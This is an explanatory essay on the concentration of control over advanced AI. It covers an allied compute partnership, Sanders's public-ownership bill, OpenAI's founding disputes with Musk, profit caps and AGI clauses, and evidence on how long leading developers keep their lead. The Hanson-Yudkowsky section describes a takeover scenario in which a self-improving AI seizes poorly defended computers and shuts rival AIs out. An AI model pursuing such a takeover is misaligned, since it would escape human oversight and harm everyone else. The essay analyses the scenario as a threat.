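The partnership would begin with a pilot and expand if it worked. Eventually it could take in the remaining private and national projects, and chip makers could give it priority or even sell their best chips only to the partnership. Such exclusive sales would give it exclusive control through compute instead of a licence.

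Using his own judgment, Belfield ranks this allied partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, because more members mean more chances for spies, and last on feasibility.

He calls a purely national project "a significant concentration of power" that someone could use to undermine democracy. He thinks allies and investors would reduce this danger because they would demand information before paying. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, shows how secret a national project can be. Its leaders hid it from the vice president, the cabinet and nearly all of Congress.

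Belfield expects the US government to inform or consult its partners but make the final decisions itself. He considers giving every country a vote, but thinks this would risk deadlock or let the other countries outvote the US. Partners would instead influence the project by raising objections and, if necessary, leaving.

A country's threat to leave could be serious at first, since companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make equipment and chips that the United States needs. But the computers would be in the United States under American security, and a country that left couldn't take the trained models with it. It could only withhold future supplies, which would matter less if the models were already powerful enough to give the United States a lasting advantage. East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence.

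A technical veto would be stronger. In a separate proposal for controlling chip exports, Belfield describes hardware that starts a training run only after every party has approved it with a digital signature. If the partnership used such chips, an ally could block a run without leaving. The US government would have to accept that limit, but Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions, which suggests it probably wouldn't.

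The partnership would separate profit from control more sharply than an ordinary investment does. The companies could earn money from the models but would no longer have the final say over how they were trained.

### Public ownership of half the industry

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published in The New York Times in June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. He argues that the companies built AI from humanity's books, art, conversations and code, mostly without permission, so humanity should share in the wealth. A public fund would hold the stock, and the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board so it could block harmful decisions.

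Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work so that the public got its share of that part. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund could start by paying everyone in America over $1,000 a year.

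The payments would change who profits, and control would go to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the American Action Forum, the commission would exercise all the voting and governance rights attached to the stock and choose the fund's representatives on company boards.

With half of the votes, the government could block a decision but not force one through. This resembles Bostrom's double veto, except that the government would act from inside the company, where it could see plans before they became products. It would have less power to block decisions where founders have ten votes a share, because half of the ordinary stock would carry much less than half of the votes. The public directors would then matter more.

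Goertzel replies to Sanders that a government is also a single controller. The bill would make this worse in one respect by giving the same commission votes and directors at every leading developer. Today the companies compete and can expose one another's failures. A president who placed loyalists on the commission would have influence over all of them at once, in addition to the army and the police. The Senate and the bipartisan list would make this harder, unless Congress and the president were on the same side.

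On the other hand, the public can vote out a president but not a company's founders. Private shareholders would also keep the other half of the stock, so the commission couldn't run the companies alone. Goertzel's objection is stronger against full nationalisation, or against Belfield's partnership once it has absorbed its competitors.

Others object to government shareholding itself. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned against it, although Trump had hinted at favouring public stakes. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) notes that Trump's administration had already taken roughly 10% of the chip maker Intel and a "golden share" that gives it unusual powers over U.S. Steel. The magazine considers both a form of creeping nationalisation. The two deals also show that a government can acquire control rights one company at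 a time, without a commission or a general law.

Reason argues that fears of permanent dominance are usually wrong, noting that people saw Facebook as unstoppable until teenagers lost interest. That is a good warning about ordinary technology companies, but it is less reassuring about a company whose AI helps build its own successor, because the company would keep its research advantage even if customers left.

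Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) raises a different problem, that public ownership ties the public's interest to corporate profits. At a value of $7 trillion, a 5% dividend would pay each American about $1,000 a year. If a long safety pause halved the companies' value, the payment would fall to about $500. Voters might then oppose the kind of decision the commission was supposed to make. The essay favors AI models run by public bodies, which would give people an alternative to the companies' products without making the government dependent on the companies' share prices. However, taxpayers would have to pay for the compute.

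By September Sanders wanted to go further. On the day OpenAI released its Astra model, he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His legislation would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent anyone from building it. Yudkowsky had similarly called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, in his Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). If no developer can be trusted with superintelligence, reducing their number to a few doesn't go far enough. Enforcing a ban would still give someone a great deal of power, because they would have to inspect the world's largest data centres and shut down any that broke the rules. But they could do this without owning a superintelligence.

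## The case for taking investors' money on conditions

Unless governments stop them, private developers will keep raising money to build AGI, and researchers who refuse to join in will have little say over what those developers build. Researchers could instead accept investors' money but limit what investors get in return. OpenAI's founders worked through this reasoning in emails between 2015 and 2018. The company later published some of the emails to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and others became public as evidence in the case. Each side picked messages that helped it, but together they show how people who feared exclusive control came to need a great deal of outside money.

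### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed hiring many of the field's top 50 researchers for a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

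A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The plan would have kept AGI from Google, but it would still have left five people in charge.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, that if nobody can stop AI, refusing to build it only changes who does. But anyone who distrusts the current leader can reason the same way, and each person who acts on it adds a competitor. According to OpenAI (2024), when Musk left the company in 2018, he said that Google needed a serious rival and that he would build one himself. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams make a disaster more likely. Founding OpenAI could still have been worthwhile if it proved much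 more careful than Google, but nobody could know in 2015 whether it would.

Competing was expensive for OpenAI even before its founders thought much about compute. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for everyone on the team, and OpenAI soon raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

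OpenAI's founders did not plan to prevent exclusive control by publishing their research. In January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email that recommended Scott Alexander's essay against making AI open. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup." If OpenAI was going to keep its most powerful technology secret, protecting the public would depend on who controlled the company.

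### A small deal with Microsoft

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's software, suggest improvements and "evangelize" it to other researchers. Musk replied that the terms made him nauseous. He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract, so that either side could stop at any time. Altman said the team had wanted more certainty that the machines would be available.

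Four days later one of Musk's aides reported that Microsoft had dropped the promotion and would do the deal "for a full $50m", with either side free to end it at any time. It's unclear whether the $50 million was the new price or the value of the discount. If it was the price, OpenAI gave up $40 million in savings to avoid advertising for Microsoft, and Musk thought avoiding it was worth far more than $50 million. Microsoft still got some publicity. The judge in Musk's lawsuit wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) that Microsoft supplied the discounted computing in exchange for a mention as a sponsor.

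These conditions were fairly easy to win because Microsoft was asking for publicity and customers, not control, and OpenAI could get computing elsewhere. Either side could end the deal, so Microsoft could have switched off the machines in the middle of an experiment. That risk is tolerable for a lab that can move its work to another supplier, but much more serious for one whose next model needs a computer that only one company is willing to build.

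### The bill for compute

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that top people's ideas mattered more than huge clusters of computers. By June 2017 he gave size and speed much more weight. Previously, a bigger cluster had let a lab run more experiments at once. He considered this a small advantage, so a university could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, which could be 100 times bigger without taking much longer to run. In emails that OpenAI released, Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

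The following month he asked to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. They would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. That limit was over 800 times the purchase he was proposing, but it was probably still too low, since Anthropic spent nearly three-quarters as much on compute and infrastructure in 2025 alone.

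Sutskever also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and suggested getting exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up. So the founders, who didn't want Google to have AGI to itself, were considering an exclusive deal of their own. They saw it as a way to overtake a much richer company, but it would have shut out other small labs.

Donors seemed unlikely to pay for all this. According to Brockman's notes, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk told his co-founders in November 2017 that he had provided 70% of the cash, that some of the famous names on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people they had approached were interested in donating but had a "very large appetite" for investing.

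That difference is the strongest practical reason for taking investors' money. Rich people who would donate millions might invest billions if they could share in the profits. Brockman had already outlined a plan in July 2017: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit research and hardware business from 2018, and a government project at some unknown date. He seems to have seen private investment as a step toward public control.

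### What Musk asked for

Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company. His co-founders proposed equal shares. Brockman later testified that Musk declined, stormed around the table, picked up a painting Sutskever had brought as a gift and walked out, according to The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI*. Altman testified that Musk at one point asked for 90% of the equity, The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) reports. By early September he wanted between 50% and 60%, and he also wanted to be chief executive.

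In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed that the first investors, among whom he would have a large majority, appoint four directors. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably to 16. At 16, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes.

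His rule for changing the board makes this much less reassuring. Nobody could join or leave unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could block a new member, so Musk's four could have kept their majority indefinitely. Even on a board of 16, any two of Musk's directors could have blocked the removal of any of the four. The co-founders would have had the same veto, but they would have gained nothing by blocking changes to a board that could outvote them. Musk wrote the email late at night as a rough sketch, and lawyers might have fixed the problem.

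The co-founders had been ready to concede a great deal. In late August Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, summarised Sutskever and Brockman's terms. They could accept near-full control for Musk at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but they insisted on an ironclad agreement that control would be shared after two or three years, whatever happened to any of them. Musk was offering only his expectation that he would later give up control. He found the list "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

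### The email of 20 September

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms anyway. On 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed "hubristic" to think seriously about succeeding.

They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he didn't want this. But he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They feared that he would later change his mind and keep control.

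Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and the email's senders shared that worry. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could build a different one. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. Presumably it could then carry on if they left.

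Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, or why his stated reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was his main motivation and how it fitted his political goals. Altman told the court that he had been considering a run for governor of California at the time. Sutskever and Brockman also blamed themselves, admitting that they had not pressed the question of control because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. In his private notes from that month, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

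Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Within the hour he added that his earlier terms were no longer available. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI calls this a rejection of Musk's terms, although Sutskever and Brockman asked in the email for a meeting to resolve the problem, and Musk ended the talks. Even so, they had something definite to lose by objecting, unlike Yudkowsky in 2004.

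### Musk's account

At the 2026 trial, Musk testified that he had wanted a majority stake and four of the seven board seats only at first, and that new shareholders would have diluted his control. He compared this with Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to about 15%, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). His email of 13 September shows that he didn't invent this explanation for the trial. *Musk Sought Control Of OpenAI To Fund Mars City, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman also acknowledged under questioning that Musk had said his stake would "change quickly".

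Altman testified that Musk would not commit in writing to giving up long-term control. Brockman said that Musk intended to decide for himself when to give it up, according to Geo News' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars, helped turn OpenAI 'for profit'*. Both sides could be right, since Musk may sincerely have expected to lose control but been unwilling to guarantee it. Among his other companies, Tesla supports his account, but Altman pointed to SpaceX, where Musk has kept control through shares with extra votes.

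Musk had reasons besides ambition to want control. Sutskever testified that Musk thought his other businesses had suffered when he loosened his grip. Musk was also the largest donor, and he had some reason to distrust his co-founders. Brockman assured him, through Zilis, that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit, then wrote in November 2017 that they couldn't say they were committed to it, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

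OpenAI replies that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit, which included two more board seats for Musk and a promise not to quit for some time. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late (*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, Los Angeles Times, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about 2017.

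Musk and his co-founders were closer on profit than their later quarrel suggests. The judge wrote that Musk insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor", but according to the fuller call notes that OpenAI published, he was looking for something essentially philanthropic that was also a company. They could all imagine a business with a charitable purpose, but they couldn't agree on who should control it.

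### Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given OpenAI an immediate budget of $1 billion. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, argued in January 2018 that OpenAI was burning through cash and couldn't match Google's scale. He said that publishing its research might be helping Google, which could copy any advance. A for-profit OpenAI would attract investors, but they might push it in the wrong directions. Tesla could instead pay for the research by selling self-driving cars.

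Merging OpenAI into a company Musk ran would have removed the need to please many investors. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to earn money for its shareholders. In his November notes, Brockman ranked their preferred options: a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something new. The founders also considered raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency. Musk initially agreed but then decided it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

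Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying for its offices until 2020. That December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI did need that much money, and his former colleagues were able to raise it.

### An argument about structures

In their email, Sutskever and Brockman predicted that Musk would keep control, based on how he had behaved in the negotiation. They also argued more generally that nobody should be in a position to become a dictator by choosing to. Altman made this second argument in court when he said that one person should not control AGI "no matter how good their intents are".

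The better argument against giving one person control doesn't depend on that person's intentions, because intentions can change and other people can't check them. The person can also die. According to Altman, when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, he said it might pass to his children. Even someone who trusted Musk completely would also have had to trust whoever inherited his shares.

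Suppose there is a 10% chance that any one person would abuse absolute control. If abuse requires three people to agree, and each decides independently, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if one of them chose the other two for their loyalty, the chance could be almost 10% again. Dividing control therefore helps only as far as the people who share it are willing to oppose one another.

Taken literally, though, the argument rules out too much, because any organisation able to act has some group of people who could misuse it. The five people Altman proposed in 2015 were one such group. Refusing Musk's terms was also risky. If OpenAI had run out of money, Google would have had one fewer competitor, and the founders feared a dictatorship there too.

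Sutskever and Brockman partly answered this by saying they could create a different structure. But in September 2017 they had no structure that could raise billions of dollars, and didn't announce one for another 18 months. Their argument was a very good reason to keep looking but a weaker reason to give up their largest source of money, and they might have regretted giving it up if no other investor had come forward.

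### How the protective devices work

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit, with a limit on what investors could earn. Nonprofit control and limits on returns are two of the five main ways of taking investors' money on conditions.

| Device | How it should work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A nonprofit governs the company; investors share the profits but don't choose the board | Directors who will put the mission ahead of the next round of funding |
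| Capped profit | An investor's return stops at a fixed multiple, and the rest goes to the nonprofit | A cap low enough to matter, which later investors will also accept |
| AGI clause | A partner's rights change or end once somebody declares AGI | The definition of AGI, and who makes the declaration |
| Ethics board | A panel, usually with outside members, reviews how the owner uses the technology and may forbid some uses | Full information, and the power to enforce a refusal |
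| Independent trust | Trustees with no financial stake choose some or all of the directors | Trustees who understand the company, and rules that stop investors from replacing them |

OpenAI's draft announcement explains how nonprofit control would work. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign a statement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their money. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

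The cap limits what investors can receive to a fixed multiple of what they invest. For OpenAI's first investors, the multiple was 100. Under that cap, the imaginary investor who paid $25 million for a technology that turned out to be worth $1 trillion would receive $2.5 billion, and the nonprofit would get the other $997.5 billion.

But that investor would probably have refused. If a project will either reach a cap of *m* times the investment or earn nothing, the investor breaks even on average only if the chance of success is at least 1/*m*. For a cap of 100 times, that is 1%, and the imaginary investor put the chance at one in 40,000. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion for up to $20 billion of the profits. If that were an all-or-nothing bet, it would break even on average at a 5% chance of success.

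Caps therefore suit a lab that already looks fairly likely to succeed. A lab with a small chance of success has to set its cap so high that the cap will matter only if the lab is extremely successful. According to the judge's order, OpenAI's profit cap came to more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after that.

A cap limits investors' earnings but not their control, so it needs to be paired with a term that does limit control. An AGI clause does this by excluding the most powerful technology from the deal. But AI may improve without crossing any obvious line, so it may be unclear when the clause applies. If the developer decides when AGI has arrived, it can end its partner's rights just as they become most valuable, so the partner will want a demanding definition. If the partner has to agree, it has good reason to keep denying that AGI has arrived.

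An ethics board can be useful when a lab sells itself outright, because the founders no longer have the votes to stop a misuse. But the board usually can't act until someone proposes a use. An independent trust has influence earlier, since it chooses the directors who will make the proposals. However, trustees who disagree with one decision may have little recourse except to choose different directors later.

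### Whether the objection applies to OpenAI's own structure

On paper, the 2019 structure addressed Sutskever and Brockman's objection fairly well. The nonprofit's board had eight members, three of them employees, and no one person controlled a majority. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, whereas Musk's plan would have made it nearly impossible to remove a director without his consent.

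But a small group could still entrench itself. Under the founders' original plan, the directors chose new directors by majority vote, and a nonprofit has no shareholders who could replace them. OpenAI also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company, so the nonprofit's influence over AGI depended on its right to govern that company.

Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI without a majority of votes. The 2019 agreement made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gave it a one-year exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. This was far less than Musk had asked for, but a board that wanted to defy Microsoft would have had to find another source of compute.

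Sutskever and Brockman had also credited the nonprofit's success to having both Musk and Altman in it, because Altman counterbalanced Musk, and they thought they were much worse at counterbalancing him themselves. After Musk left, Altman had no obvious counterbalance, even though Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about him. Board members and executives later testified that he resisted the board's oversight (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

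Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that employees protested when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, and that he returned five days later. Musk had told his co-founders in 2017 that their power to leave would protect them from him, but in this case the staff used their influence to protect a chief executive from the board.

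## Whether a leading developer keeps its lead

The power an exclusive licence confers depends on how soon someone else builds an equally good system. If rivals need a few months, the licence holder charges higher prices for that time. If rivals never catch up, the holder could become a dominant actor, and the limits on its investors and directors matter a great deal.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

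In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a leading developer would keep its lead. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself. It expects that by the time it emerges, its costs will be so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

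Hanson thought the closest real case was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers be used to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to make better ones, and was years ahead of everyone else. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

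Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Leads are larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards, buy from one another or own shares in one another. The kind of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other kind, but farming and industry produced far less lopsided results. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign for the future.

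Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can use its output in its own next round of work. He thought recursivity and accumulated advantage explained why human brains came to dominate the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart could improve his team's tools but not the brains using them, whereas an AI that redesigns itself also gets better at redesigning. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours.

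He also said that many people can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that takes over the internet's poorly defended computers can keep other AIs off them. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs should accumulate advantages any faster than people with tools do.

Hanson's view implies that developers stay fairly close together because they keep learning from one another, while Yudkowsky's view implies that one project's lead grows once its AI does the research. Close competition today supports Hanson, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing AI that needs little human help to improve itself. A better test would be whether leads widen as AI does more of the research.

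### Microsoft's licence to GPT-3

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is a good test of how long exclusive rights last. It had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. OpenAI kept the weights on its own machines and, starting in June, let selected users send text to the model over the internet.

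On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. The licence made Microsoft the only company outside OpenAI with access to the model itself, so it could modify GPT-3 and build it into its products. OpenAI said that everyone else could still use the model through its online service, which it opened without a waiting list in November 2021. The 2019 agreement had promised Microsoft a one-year exclusive licence to sell one model, presumably GPT-3.

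Other developers could read OpenAI's paper, which explained the model's structure and described its training data. They soon began building their own.

| Date | Developer and model | Weights, in billions | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | EleutherAI, GPT-Neo | 2.7 | Anyone could download it |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI, GPT-J | 6 | Anyone could download it |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 | 178 | Customers of AI21's online service |
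| February 2022 | EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | 20 | Anyone could download it |
| May 2022 | Meta, OPT | 175 | Researchers could apply for the weights |
| July 2022 | BigScience, BLOOM | 176 | Anyone who accepted limits on harmful uses |

Within 11 months of Microsoft's announcement, a start-up was selling access to a model the same size as GPT-3. Meta offered researchers the weights of another after 19 months. Models of the same size can differ in quality. Meta's researchers reported that OPT performed about as well as GPT-3, but BLOOM, which was trained on dozens of languages, tended to do worse in English.

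GPT-3's design leaked, much as Hanson would have predicted, but the compute needed to use it was harder to get. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on machines lent by companies, and their largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The two models of GPT-3's size whose weights were released to outsiders came from one of the world's richest companies and from BigScience, a project of about a thousand researchers using a French public supercomputer.

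Outsiders had caught up with OpenAI's earlier position, but OpenAI had also advanced. In January 2022 it introduced versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which users much preferred, and that November it launched ChatGPT.

In 2021, Microsoft used GPT-3 to let Power Apps customers write formulas in ordinary language. Its subsidiary GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. That November, Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. These products were useful but did not shut competitors out of the field. Microsoft gained more from its close relationship with OpenAI, since later contracts gave it rights to GPT-3's successors.

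Exclusive rights to a single model lose most of their value once competitors match it, even if the contract has years left, while exclusive rights to everything a developer makes stay valuable for as long as that developer stays ahead.

### How far apart the developers are now

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had led it by June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

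These figures make the lead seem to change hands more often than it does, because developers often replace their own models in first place. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, had led for the 96 days before o1, so the company held first place for 194 days in a row. Between June 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI seems to have led by Epoch's scores for all but about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

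By the end of that year, though, OpenAI's lead was tiny. In August 2025, its GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Anthropic's best model scored 144.3. OpenAI reached 161.3 the following April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 161.0 in June. The uncertainty in each score is more than ten points wide, so the two were effectively level. Anthropic had closed a gap of nearly six points in ten months, even though OpenAI kept improving.

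The leaders are also close together in people's preferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Elo ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1,424. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

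OpenAI ranked fourth on that list in a month when it ranked first on Epoch's, so which developer leads depends partly on the measure. Voters may also miss differences between models that matter more for power, such as how well they can break into networks.

Open-weight models are further behind. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with the earlier leaders. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older leader is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

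The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. But even a gap of six months is much shorter than the 19 months it took Meta to offer researchers a model the size of GPT-3.

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a seven-week lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up. That advantage can win a lot of customers, but it is a weak basis for lasting control. A lead this short would produce a dominant actor only if the leader gained a decisive ability during those weeks or the lead started growing.

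### Stronger models behind closed doors

Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. In between, o1 lost first place on Epoch's index, so for a few weeks OpenAI ranked behind a competitor even though it had already announced a stronger model.

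The Indian Express reports that, besides the three internal models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, METR identified one from 2022 that the company never released. Public rankings have therefore been incomplete since at least 2022.

Release dates are a misleading measure of a developer's lead when developers wait for different lengths of time before releasing their models, and outsiders rarely know how long anyone has waited. Suppose one developer releases each model as soon as it is finished, while another first uses its models in-house for four months. If they finish equally good models on the same day, the second will appear to be four months behind. If they release equally good models on the same day, they will appear level, even though the second finished four months earlier.

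Developers can also get more out of the same model than outsiders can. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor.) Wildeford's number is offhand, but a company with thousands of copies of a model working on its research has an advantage that leaderboards don't measure.

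Any large developer can keep a model hidden, so doing so doesn't prove that a company is secretly ahead. But this secrecy makes the gaps Epoch reports a poor guide to how far ahead a company might be in its own research.

### Whether Anthropic is pulling away

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far about what happens inside a leading developer. It found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's progress for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to check. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

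METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. The AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

The recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky described now exists in a mild form, because Anthropic's models help produce better models. Hanson could reply that he expected tools to improve one another in this way, and that Anthropic's competitors have such tools too.

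It is much less clear whether Anthropic is gaining on those competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer in its calculation. Taken at face value, this means that in one year Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress at the old pace, while the field made 1.4. Anthropic would then have gained half a year at the old pace, or a little over four months at the field's current pace.

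METR offers two less dramatic explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Much of Anthropic's gain may also have been catching up, because it started the period behind OpenAI, and a company that is behind can grow faster by adopting what the leader has already shown to work.

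The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on choices in the analysis. Including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. If so, part of the acceleration is only a return to normal.

METR saw no shortage of ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Even well-informed people had misjudged the pace. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

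Anthropic's reasons for redacting the report suggest that it thinks competitors could erode its advantage if they knew more about its methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and also said that the information was commercially sensitive.

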